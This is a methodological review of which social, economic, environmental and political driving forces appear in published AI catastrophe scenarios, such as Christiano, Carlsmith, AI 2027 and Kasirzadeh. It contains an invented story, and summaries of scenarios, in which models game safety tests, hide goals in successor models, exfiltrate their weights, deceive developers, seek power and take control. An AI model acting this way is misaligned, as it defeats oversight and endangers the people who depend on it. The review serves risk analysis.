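# Which driving forces AI catastrophe scenarios include and which they leave out

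## What is a driving force, and how can one tell whether a scenario uses it?

A driving force, or driver, is any factor whose change alters the course, timing or ending of an AI catastrophe scenario. These scenarios are accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Researchers, AI companies and governments have published many of them, some as arguments in numbered steps and others as stories with dates and an ending. They explain how a model might pick up an unwanted goal or help someone build a weapon, but they differ a good deal in how they treat the world around the model, including who pays for the data centres, who votes and where the electricity comes from.

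An invented story, told twice, shows how much can depend on a single driving force. In 2029 a company trains a model to do AI research. Training rewards the model for passing safety tests, and the model learns to behave well only when it detects a test. The company sets thousands of copies to work on a successor, and the copies build their own hidden aims into it. The successor sends its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to data centres abroad. By 2031 people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system, an outcome known as loss of control.

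The second telling has the same company, model and flaw, but the company has borrowed heavily to build its data centres, and the state has guaranteed the loans. In 2029 interest rates jump, the state struggles to sell its own bonds, and the finance minister withdraws the guarantee. Work stops on the half-built site where the company planned to train the successor. That winter, people whose taxes and power bills have gone up blockade the other sites, and at the next election they vote in a government that bans training large models without outside inspection. The inspectors get eighteen months they would not otherwise have had. They find the hidden behaviour, and the company never trains the successor.

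### Threat models, scenarios and pathways

A threat model is a step-by-step argument about how AI could cause a given harm. Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, build a threat model from a development model of how people develop a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Shah's diagram starts from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model to fit its training data, and leaves out whoever paid for the training or allowed it.

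Some AI companies use the term more narrowly. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors", meaning people with harmful intentions, could use an advanced model to bring about a catastrophe. That definition would exclude the invented story, in which nobody at the company means any harm. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "risk pathway modeling" instead. The wider sense, which covers scenarios with or without an attacker, is better for comparing texts.

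A pathway is the chain of events from present AI systems to a catastrophe. A scenario is a narrative of one possible future, with or without an assigned probability. A scenario exercise is a structured process, such as a workshop, foresight project or game, in which people write or play through several scenarios. The two tellings above are therefore two scenarios that share one threat model, and they follow the same pathway until the loans fail.

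Risk analysts want scenarios to include more than technical steps. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario specifies the first hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between (including human actions), the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. A budget, an election or a drought would be among the conditions and barriers. The developer whose framework appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that the pathway to catastrophe is "often extremely complex, involving numerous external elements beyond the frontier AI model", but limits its own threat scenarios to an essential part of that pathway.

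### Where the STEEP checklist comes from

STEEP is a checklist of five kinds of driver: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. It began as advice to company managers. In 1967 Francis Aguilar of Harvard Business School published *Scanning the Business Environment*, a book about how managers learn what is going on outside their firm. Choo (2001), in *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning*, credits Aguilar's field research on managers with four modes of scanning. Young (2023), in *PESTEL and scanning*, points out that the book also divided a firm's surroundings into four areas: economic, technological, political and social. The "environment" in the title meant those surroundings, and the four areas did not include nature.

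How nature got onto the list is less certain. *PESTLE Analysis*, by the training company RapidBI, credits Arnold Brown with rearranging Aguilar's areas as "STEP" for the American Institute of Life Insurance, and places a version with ecology after that. RapidBI admits that the history is hard to establish, so the attribution to Brown is tentative. The insurers' interest in scanning has better support. In *Futurism* (Kraegel, Anderson and colleagues, 1979), a panel discussion among actuaries, the programme director Ronna Klingenberg recalled that the industry was selling policies to the nuclear family while women were taking jobs and unmarried couples were becoming more common. The industry had nearly missed this social driver because it lay outside the business its managers knew best. The institute responded with an early warning system. Insurance executives read more than a hundred publications,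 from *Harvard Business Review* to *Mother Jones*, and wrote abstracts of anything that hinted at a shift. A committee met every two months to look for patterns in the abstracts.

Scenario planning took up the same headings. Herman Kahn had introduced scenarios into military planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock made it famous. Peter Schwartz later gave the method a popular form in *The Art of the Long View*. According to the summary on the website Japan in Canada, Japan in Canada's *The Art of the Long View by Peter Schwartz*, driving forces in Schwartz's sense are the fundamental forces that affect how a scenario comes out, and they fall into the five STEEP categories. Magee and Sussman (2008), in a lecture at MIT, set out the order of work. Planners fix the decision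 they face, list the local factors that bear on it, and look for the larger forces behind those factors. They then rank everything by importance and uncertainty before they write any story. (Foresight practitioners call a driver that ranks high on both a critical uncertainty.)

Choo reviews several studies suggesting that firms benefit from scanning their surroundings. In one, 28 American corporations that did so had better price/earnings ratios between 1975 and 1980 than 22 that did not. But well-run firms may simply be the ones that can afford to scan, and a result about share prices is not evidence that STEEP's five headings are the right ones for catastrophes. The reasons for using STEEP here are more modest. It is old, many people know it, and nobody designed it to make AI scenarios look good or bad.

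Governments use STEEP too. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends it for a comprehensive view of possible drivers of change. The fullest definitions of the STEEP categories are in *Policy Fit for the Future*, an Australian government primer by Hartigan, Horobin and colleagues (2024). The middle column of the table below follows those definitions, and the AI examples are invented.

| Kind of driver | What it covers | Two AI examples |
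|---|---|---|
| Social | Behaviour, demographics, attitudes, culture | Millions of people let a chatbot decide how they vote; hospitals short of young staff hand decisions to AI |
| Technological | New and changing technologies | A new training method lets models plan over months; a monitoring tool exposes a model's hidden aims |
| Economic | Trade, employment, supply chains, capital | Lenders stop financing data centres; rival firms cut their safety testing to release first |
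| Environmental | The natural and built environment, climate | A drought leaves data centres without cooling water; a power grid has no room for new sites |
| Political | Governments and power, at home and abroad | A state seizes an AI company during a military crisis; a new government bans models above a set size |

The checklist is an awkward fit for AI catastrophe scenarios because technology is their subject, whereas for Aguilar's managers it was one outside force among several. The technological row will almost always contain a driver, so a comparison of scenarios has to look mainly at the other four rows.

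### The coding rule

Coding means assigning passages of a text to categories by a stated rule, so that readers can compare texts. The first step is to write the factor down as something specific. Hartigan and colleagues recommend "the use of AI in automating white-collar work" over plain "automation", and they prefer the conditions that lead to a war over the war itself. The coder then finds every passage on the factor and gives it one of four roles:

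- **Absent.** The text does not mention the factor.
- **Setting.** The text mentions the factor, but the factor changes nothing.
- **Effect.** AI changes the factor, and nothing later in the text depends on that change.
- **Driver.** The factor changes the course of events.

A deletion test identifies drivers by holding one factor as it was when the story opened and leaving everything else as written. If the ending or its timing changes, the factor is a driver. In the second telling above, the fiscal crisis is a driver because without the jump in interest rates, the guarantee stands, the site opens on schedule, and the successor trains before any inspector arrives. The test has a precedent in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which counts a trend as a driver only when it acts on the policy area under study.

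The coder has to apply the test to the author's logic, not to the coder's own opinions. If millions of people lose their jobs in a scenario and nothing follows from it, the coder codes unemployment as an "effect", even if the coder is convinced that mass unemployment would bring down a government.

A scenario can take a factor seriously and still make it an effect. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what Earth's future technology might look like from far away, builds its scenarios from political, economic, social and technological factors. The paper says explicitly that it does not neglect the environment, but it treats the environment as an "emergent property" of each scenario. The environment therefore results from the other four factors, which makes it an effect by the rule above.

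Many factors are both a result of AI and a cause of what comes next, and these count as drivers. Gradual disempowerment depends on such factors. In this scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a sudden takeover. AI takes people's jobs, and people without jobs have less influence over governments that used to need their work and taxes. Job losses should therefore be coded as a driver as well as an effect, because the argument depends on what they cause.

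The coder then gives each driver a direction. A brake makes the pathway slower or less likely, and an accelerant makes it faster or more likely. The same factor can have different directions in different texts. The fiscal crisis was a brake in the story above, but it would be an accelerant in a third version where the bankrupt state dismisses half its civil servants and hands tax collection, benefits and border control to the flawed model because it is the cheapest replacement available. If a factor works in both directions at different points in one text, the coder records both, with the passage for each.

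Some single sentences are harder to code, such as this one, also invented: "By 2030 AI had put one office worker in five out of a job, and governments were too busy with the protests to watch the laboratories." A coder who stops at the comma will mark unemployment as an effect, since AI caused it. The second half suggests a driver, because unemployment leads to protests that draw attention away from the laboratories. To decide, the coder has to use the rest of the story to work out what would happen if there were no job losses, and so no protests to distract governments. If a model escapes through a fault that any routine inspection would have caught, there is no escape without the unemployment, so unemployment is a driver and an accelerant. If the model can deceive even the most careful inspectors and would have escaped on the same day anyway, unemployment is an effect. If attentive inspectors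 would have delayed the escape by a year, unemployment is again a driver, because it changes the timing even though the ending is the same.

### Limits of coding

The five categories overlap. An arms race, for example, could be political or economic. Hartigan and colleagues put geopolitics and defence under political and business under economic, and they suggest splitting any driver that seems to belong in two categories. A race between two governments for military advantage is then political, a race between companies for customers is economic, and a text that contains both gets two entries. Splitting raises the count, but this is acceptable to Hartigan and colleagues because their primer is for workshops, where the aim is to collect more ideas. They tell facilitators not to let groups argue over which category a driver belongs in. Anyone who wants to compare texts, however, has to settle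 the categories first and keep to them.

The choice of headings also limits which forces a coder or a workshop can find. The workshop behind *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) discussed the future of the semiconductor industry. It started from a seven-part framework related to STEEP and cut it to four dimensions: technological, political and legal, environmental, and social and ethical. Economics, one of Aguilar's original four areas, had no heading of its own, although semiconductors are one of the world's most capital-intensive industries.

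Counting how often a scenario mentions a driver does not measure how much that driver affects the outcome. A scenario may mention computer chips forty times and an election only once, yet the election may decide the outcome. The deletion test partly solves this problem, but it shows only whether a driver matters, not how much. A driver that delays the catastrophe by a month gets the same code as one that prevents it.

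The test can also fail when two causes are each enough on their own. If military rivalry and commercial competition would each have made the company skip its safety tests, deleting either one changes nothing, so the test would wrongly count neither as a driver. The solution is to delete both together and code both as drivers if the ending changes. Many threat models have no plot, so for those the test is whether the conclusion still follows without the factor.

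A driving force is coded "absent" whatever the reason for leaving it out, so the code is not a criticism in itself. An author may leave out public finance, for example, because it would make no difference, because another specialist is better placed to deal with it, or because the author accepts technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts.

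Coding requires judgement, so a second reader needs to check the first reader's codes. Inter-coder agreement is the degree to which two people assign the same codes when they work separately on the same texts with the same rule. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches that would occur by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. No published review appears to have coded AI catastrophe scenarios for all five kinds of driver, so there is no outside set of codes for comparison. The codes in the following tables come from a single reading without a second coder, so each entry includes the passage it is based on for readers to check.

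## What have earlier reviews of the AI risk literature counted?

Earlier reviews of the AI risk literature have counted harms, outcomes, technical causes and the reasons people write scenarios, but none appears to have counted driving forces. Some of their figures contradict the simplest form of the complaint that research on AI risk ignores society. The reviews' methods also show how a count can omit a driving force without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

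### Harms in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The figure hardest to reconcile with that complaint comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that other authors have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) built it by searching academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, checking the works those documents cited and the works that cited them, and asking the people who wrote the documents what else to include. They copied out each risk with a quotation and a page number, and sorted it as its author had presented it, without adding an interpretation.

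The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, from August 2024, drew on 43 documents. Of these, 76% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 73% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. By spring 2025 the database had grown to 1,612 risks from 65 documents. By then, 75% of the documents covered system safety and 76% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a fourth version in December 2025 brought the total to 74 documents and more than 1,700 risks.

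So people who classify AI risks do, as a group, consider society. But the share of documents can overstate how much, since a document counts towards the 76% even if it lists only one socioeconomic risk among dozens of technical ones. Of the individual risks, 26% concern system safety and 19% are socioeconomic. Many of the documents also cover biased decisions, toxic content and leaks of personal data, so the 76% is not specific to catastrophes.

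Another problem is that the repository records harms, which are not necessarily drivers. The table below lists the six subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm, with shortened definitions and the 2025 percentages from Slattery and colleagues. The last column applies the coding rule to the definitions alone, so its judgements are about the repository's headings, not the documents behind them.

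| Subdomain | What it covers | Share of documents | Share of all risks | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | AI concentrates power and resources in the groups that own it | 41% | 4% | Effect |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Automation removes jobs or lowers their quality | 41% | 3% | Effect |
| Economic and cultural devaluation | AI output makes human work and skill worth less | 35% | 2% | Effect |
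| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems | 21% | 1% | Driver |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight fall behind AI development, so nobody manages the risks properly | 30% | 4% | Driver |
| Environmental harm | Data centres use energy, and hardware has a material and carbon footprint | 38% | 4% | Effect |

Four of the six rows cover only what AI does to the world. Environmental harm, for example, means damage from data centres and hardware, and no row covers a drought that shuts data centres down. The other two, competitive dynamics and governance failure, describe conditions that make a dangerous AI system more likely. Together they make up roughly a quarter of the risks in this domain. Slattery and colleagues list competitive dynamics among the relatively underexplored subjects. It accounts for 1% of all the risks in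 the database, compared with 8% for exposure to toxic content.

Some of the four effects may well be drivers in the original documents. An author might argue that AI concentrates wealth in a few companies, that those companies then buy political influence, and that governments therefore never regulate them. A database of separate risks can include each of these steps but not how one leads to the next. Gradual disempowerment would probably become several unconnected entries.

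The repository also sorts risks by who or what caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The documents attribute 39% of risks to human decisions or actions and 41% to those of AI systems. The remaining 20% are classed as "other", a category that includes every case in which the document left the cause unclear and would presumably also include causes such as a jump in interest rates or a failed harvest.

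The average document covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 19, so it would be unfair to single out any one document for leaving things out. These counts don't measure how likely or serious a risk is. Expert surveys, such as MIT's Delphi study of 272 experts, address that question.

### Laws and policy documents

Power centralization and environmental harm are fairly common in classifications of AI risk but seem to be much rarer in AI laws and policies. The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents against the same 24 subdomains. The documents came from AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency received the most coverage. Power centralization,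 economic and cultural devaluation, and environmental harm were among the five subdomains with the least coverage. In the repository's own documents, environmental harm is about as common as security vulnerabilities (38% and 37%).

The MIT team suggests that some topics are more mature in policy debates or fit more easily into existing legal concepts. Another possible explanation is that governments address some topics through laws that may never mention AI, and so would not appear in a dataset of AI policy. For example, a government can deal with concentrated power through competition law, and with the emissions of data centres through energy and planning law.

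The language model tended to rate documents too highly when they used the vocabulary of governance, so the high rank of governance failure is suspect. Most of the documents are US federal proposals written in English. Even perfect ratings would only identify the harms that lawmakers have in mind. A bill about job losses, for example, need not address how those losses would affect the course of AI development.

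### Loss-of-control scenarios with a price

The deletion test can't be applied to a classification, because a classification has no plot. Scenarios should be a better source, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed many of them. The review started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and applied three filters.

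Stix and colleagues first filtered for causal detail. They counted a passage as a scenario if it told a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome, or if it gave an abstract but highly detailed argument for how AI could cause that outcome. The scenario then had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the *International AI Safety Report*. Forty scenarios met both criteria. Of these, only 12 were concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to put a price on the outcome, using either a published estimate for a similar disaster or their own rough calculation.

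Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four end in a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated costs run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate. Everything is lost, so there is no need to work out the extent of the damage.

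Human disempowerment is missing from the list because Stix and colleagues put it out of scope in a footnote, citing their method and the uncertain nature of the outcome. The obstacle was more likely the method's use of economic damage to measure severity than its causal detail filter, which a careful abstract argument was enough to pass. A pandemic or a blackout has a date, a place and earlier cases with known costs, but a slow loss of human influence has none of these. It might even happen while the economy grows, and the method would then detect little or no harm, even if people had lost all say over their government.

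Stix and colleagues sorted the 12 scenarios by outcome because "an overwhelming number of scenarios have multiple, often cascading, mechanisms", which they found largely impossible to separate consistently. Anyone who codes driving forces will have the same problem. The deletion test makes coding a little easier, because the coder does not have to separate the whole mechanism into parts. Still, two careful readers of a scenario with cascading causes could easily disagree about what would have happened if one cause had been absent.

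The same report also shows why the lack of a category for a driver in a review is weak evidence that the literature leaves that driver out. Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI in more critical settings and give it wider permissions. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a misaligned or malfunctioning system has enough access to cause a loss of control. This pressure is both a driver and an accelerant, because without it there would be much less reason to expect the vulnerable state. Yet their count of scenarios includes the economy only as something that AI damages and as a way to measure the damage.

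To price scenarios with no clear location, Stix and colleagues assumed in their methods section that they take place in the United States, because most of the literature does. If they are right about the literature, the elections, budgets and power grids of other countries probably get little attention in these scenarios, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Technical causes and forecasts of capability

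A review's categories sometimes determine in advance which driving forces it can count. In November 2022 the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, including Zachary Kenton and Rohin Shah, published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a review of well-known threat models. These are arguments for how misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its designers did not intend, could cause an existential catastrophe. The review sorts them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe.

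The two technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, faulty training feedback rewards outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would not choose. In goal misgeneralization, the model competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in its training. Catastrophe then comes about either through a system that seeks power or through the interaction of many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. Five of the threat models combine both causes with a power-seeking system.

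Both versions of the invented story about the AI company would fall in the same place in this scheme, because the model and its flaw are identical. The fiscal crisis determines whether a catastrophe happens, but it is neither a technical cause nor one of the two paths.

The DeepMind team deliberately restricted the review to popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, as opposed to poor human decisions about how to use AI. The longer companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, adds that the team judged each threat model by how well it helped them generate and prioritise alignment research projects. This approach makes sense for researchers deciding what to work on, but the review can't be cited as proof that the wider literature neglects society, because the team excluded the writings most likely to discuss it.

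The team still included some social content in the threat model its members found most likely if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe. The model includes the line "Important people won't understand", followed by an inadequate response from society to the warning signs. This is a driver if a better response would have stopped the system. But the model doesn't include a reason why important people would fail to understand, so a reader cannot tell whether a different government, a free press or a frightened public would have helped. The team also admitted that it had not analysed interactions between many systems very much, although people's dependence on AI matters most on that path to catastrophe.

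Later work partly widened the scope. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a 2023 reply to DeepMind's classification, called it inadequate because the technical causes needed finer distinctions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault, so economic and political drivers naturally belong in this category. The paper, however, concentrates on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

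Forecasting has a similar emphasis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews methods for predicting when AI will match human abilities across most kinds of work. These methods include expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. The report distinguishes between the dates when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. Most of the methods forecast the first date, and fewer forecast the other two.

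Social, economic and political drivers have plenty of time to take effect between those dates. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads much faster, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so the delay for AI could be far shorter. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year difference is due to the wording of the questions, so not all of it is time that society needs to adapt.

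The RAND review's use of "most" is not based on a count. Sarma and colleagues state that it is not a systematic review, and language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The claim is best treated as an informed judgement.

Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue. They list what could end both: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or government regulation. The list covers every STEEP heading except the environmental one, but they say that they do not develop the scenario in which progress stops in detail. They know about the non-technical drivers and leave them out because their report is about something else.

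Authors who wanted to include such drivers would also have few existing models to use. Sarma and colleagues say that no validated model connects technical capability to changes in society, and that computer scientists are poorly equipped to build one on their own. Their paper recommends bringing in economists and researchers who study organisations.

### Scenarios in computing research

Many computer scientists who write scenarios have quite different aims. For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, for papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. They started with 555 records, nearly all dated January 2015 to January 2025, and kept 59 papers. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

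The largest group, 22 papers, aimed to find out what users and other affected people need and value. Twelve aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, ten to provoke ethical reflection, and ten to anticipate threats. The remaining five explored how people see a novel technology. In one project, journalists played a game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons to explore a possible tool for detecting deepfakes. In another, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed which green energy technologies might help them.

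People without professional expertise wrote or evaluated the scenarios in 64% of the papers, although only five papers gave them real control over the process. This group is far more varied than the people who write most AI threat models. But a scenario can involve many kinds of people and still have no social driver. If researchers present a new device and ask how participants feel about it, the device arrives in the scenario whatever they answer. Barnett and colleagues describe the field's use of scenarios as centred on technology and aimed at adapting a design to the people it affects. Companies more often use scenarios to choose a strategy, and governance researchers use them to test policies.

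Including more kinds of people might well bring more driving forces into AI catastrophe scenarios. We can't confirm this from the review by Barnett and colleagues, because they coded who took part and for what purpose, but not the driving forces in each scenario. They also left out journals in futures studies, social science and law, where checklists such as STEEP are more common. Their screening procedure is a useful standard, since two of them screened abstracts separately until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, though this measures their agreement only on which papers to include.

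A review that codes AI catastrophe scenarios by STEEP may still exist under another name. Barnett and colleagues found six different terms for scenario methods in their 59 papers alone, so a keyword search can easily miss work that uses another term.

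## Which driving forces appear in the best-known threat models?

Competition between companies or states is a driver in all six of the threat models and scenarios compared here. Two of them include the natural environment, each in a single phrase, and one includes taxes, in a single sentence. None of the coded passages concerns an ageing or shrinking population.

The six documents are a chosen sample dating from 2019 to October 2026, and a single reader coded them. The tables and counts leave out three other well-known works, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023), *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025), because each code must be supported by a passage and the sample contains none from these works.

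### Two early threat models

The two oldest documents predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, though later authors still build on them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways to fail and rejects the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In one, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure, using proxies such as profit for value to customers and reported crime for safety. Companies, police forces and legislatures learn to improve these figures, eventually by manipulating the people they are supposed to serve. Human reasoning slowly loses influence over society's direction, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

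The other failure starts in training, where developers search through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because good performance is a way to get influence. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A shock then starts a chain of failures, and people probably cannot get rid of the systems afterwards.

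Rivalry between states is an accelerant in this account. Christiano expects that some states may try to slow down, but that "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Without that penalty, a state could remain cautious, so this report codes rivalry as both an economic and a political force. Public anger gets the weaker code of an effect, because Christiano predicts "significant populist pushes for reform" that are mostly misdirected.

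The environment appears as a natural disaster, one of the shocks that could start the final chain of failures, along with a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack. Without any such shock, the collapse would probably come later, so a natural disaster counts as a driver, though a marginal one.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry about influence-seeking systems into an argument with six premises. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. The argument is that by 2070:

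1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
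5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise in Carlsmith's argument assumes that the earlier ones are true, and he gives each a probability. In 2021 he estimated the overall risk at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised that estimate to above 10%.

The first two premises concern cost and incentives, so they are as much economic as technical. Most of the other non-technical drivers appear in Carlsmith's discussion of why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power. The system may be profitable, or its owners may fear that a competitor will deploy one first. Competition is an economic accelerant because time spent on safety is not spent on making the system more capable. A company in a race may therefore accept more risk, and its rivals may then have to do the same.

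There are also economic incentives for safety. Drug companies compete to be first too, yet this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent it. Unsafe products are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

The political and social brakes appear in a chapter on correction. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass new laws, and governments might agree to ban certain systems. Carlsmith points to nuclear accidents, which helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and to human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. Such corrections "could well be enough to avert catastrophe", but they could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from accidents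 or if cautious developers lose out to competitors. Premise 5 depends on whether these corrections work, so they count as drivers.

Climate change also plays a small role. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. If the chimps could design a vaccine in a pandemic, end climate change or make someone a billion dollars, some people would use them despite the danger. Rising oceans could likewise lead people to use an AI system they had reason to fear. That makes climate change an accelerant, because it increases the demand for risky AI. A longer passage on climate change doesn't count towards the coding because it is only an analogy. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem remains unsolved, which Carlsmith takes as a sign that warnings are not always enough.

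### *AI 2027* and its successor

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story with dates. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and discarded many drafts before reaching one they found plausible. That version ended badly, and they then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The website's introduction describes the goal as "predictive accuracy", so they presumably left out only what they did not expect to matter much or could not predict.

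In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains models to speed up its own AI research. China, short of advanced chips, pools its AI companies' work under state direction and builds a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By March, OpenBrain has fully automated its programming. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary, the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives by early 2028. The AIs take control and displace humanity in the "race" ending but not in the "slowdown" ending. This report's codes for *AI 2027* are based on the story up to May 2027 and on summaries of the rest.

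The political code is the easiest to assign in the sample. Without the rivalry with China, the American government and OpenBrain would have much less reason to hurry. American controls on chip exports slow China by helping to limit it to about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, but they also escalate the rivalry by leading some party members to discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan.

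Money speeds up AI development in the story. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its network of data centres, and annual spending on data centres across the industry soon reaches $400 billion. Nobody struggles to borrow. Unemployment is only an effect of AI progress at this stage. In late 2026 the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington, but the research continues as before.

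Kokotajlo and colleagues give precise figures for electricity, but a shortage of it does not hold anyone back in their scenario. OpenBrain's data centres draw two gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the Chinese site has enough power for the world's largest single cluster of AI chips at least a year before it has the chips. Energy is therefore part of the background rather than a driving force. The scarce resource is chips, largely for political reasons.

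Public opinion is harder to code because the two endings differ. In the co-author's summary, both countries pursue automation "over public objections", so those objections are an effect. In the slowdown ending, the public is outraged after a whistleblower leaks evidence that the AI has deceived its developers. The order of events suggests that this outrage helps bring about the slowdown, which would make it a brake.

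In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation written as a story. It has no row in the tables because it does not end in catastrophe. In the story, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret, giving governments more time to deal with job losses and concentrated power. Even so, only 8% of Americans in the story have paid work by the mid-2030s.

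A political brake thus decides the outcome of *AI 2040*, but the scenario assumes that brake. In a podcast interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called the scenario "deliberately a bit optimistic" about the government, which does what the authors recommend. The scenario is useful for checking whether the plan would work if governments adopted it, but it is not evidence that they would.

### Two accounts of gradual collapse

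*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it is destroyed by a shock it might once have survived. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imaginary 2040 in which fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible and governments watch their citizens constantly. In this world, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the wealth, and the economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

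An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Governments cannot coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

This is the only one of the six documents in which all four non-technical columns contain a driver with a clear role in the plot. Economic losses lead to riots, distrust prevents recovery, and the division into blocs makes the economic upheaval worse. All of these are accelerants, though AI at least partly causes them.

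In this scenario, a universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone, could have made up for some of the lost wages, but it fell short because of political constraints and "corporate resistance to the taxation necessary for meaningful implementation". By Kasirzadeh's logic, a poorer and angrier society is less able to survive the blackouts, so the resistance to taxation adds to the danger. The scenario includes nothing more about public finance, such as whether governments are in debt or how they pay for anything after 40% of jobs have gone.

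The paper's theoretical opening sections list the "massive energy consumption of AI training" among the social risks of AI, under a joint heading with job losses. The scenario includes the economic risks from that heading but leaves out the environmental ones. By 2040, AI helps cities save resources, and powering it is not a problem until the cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

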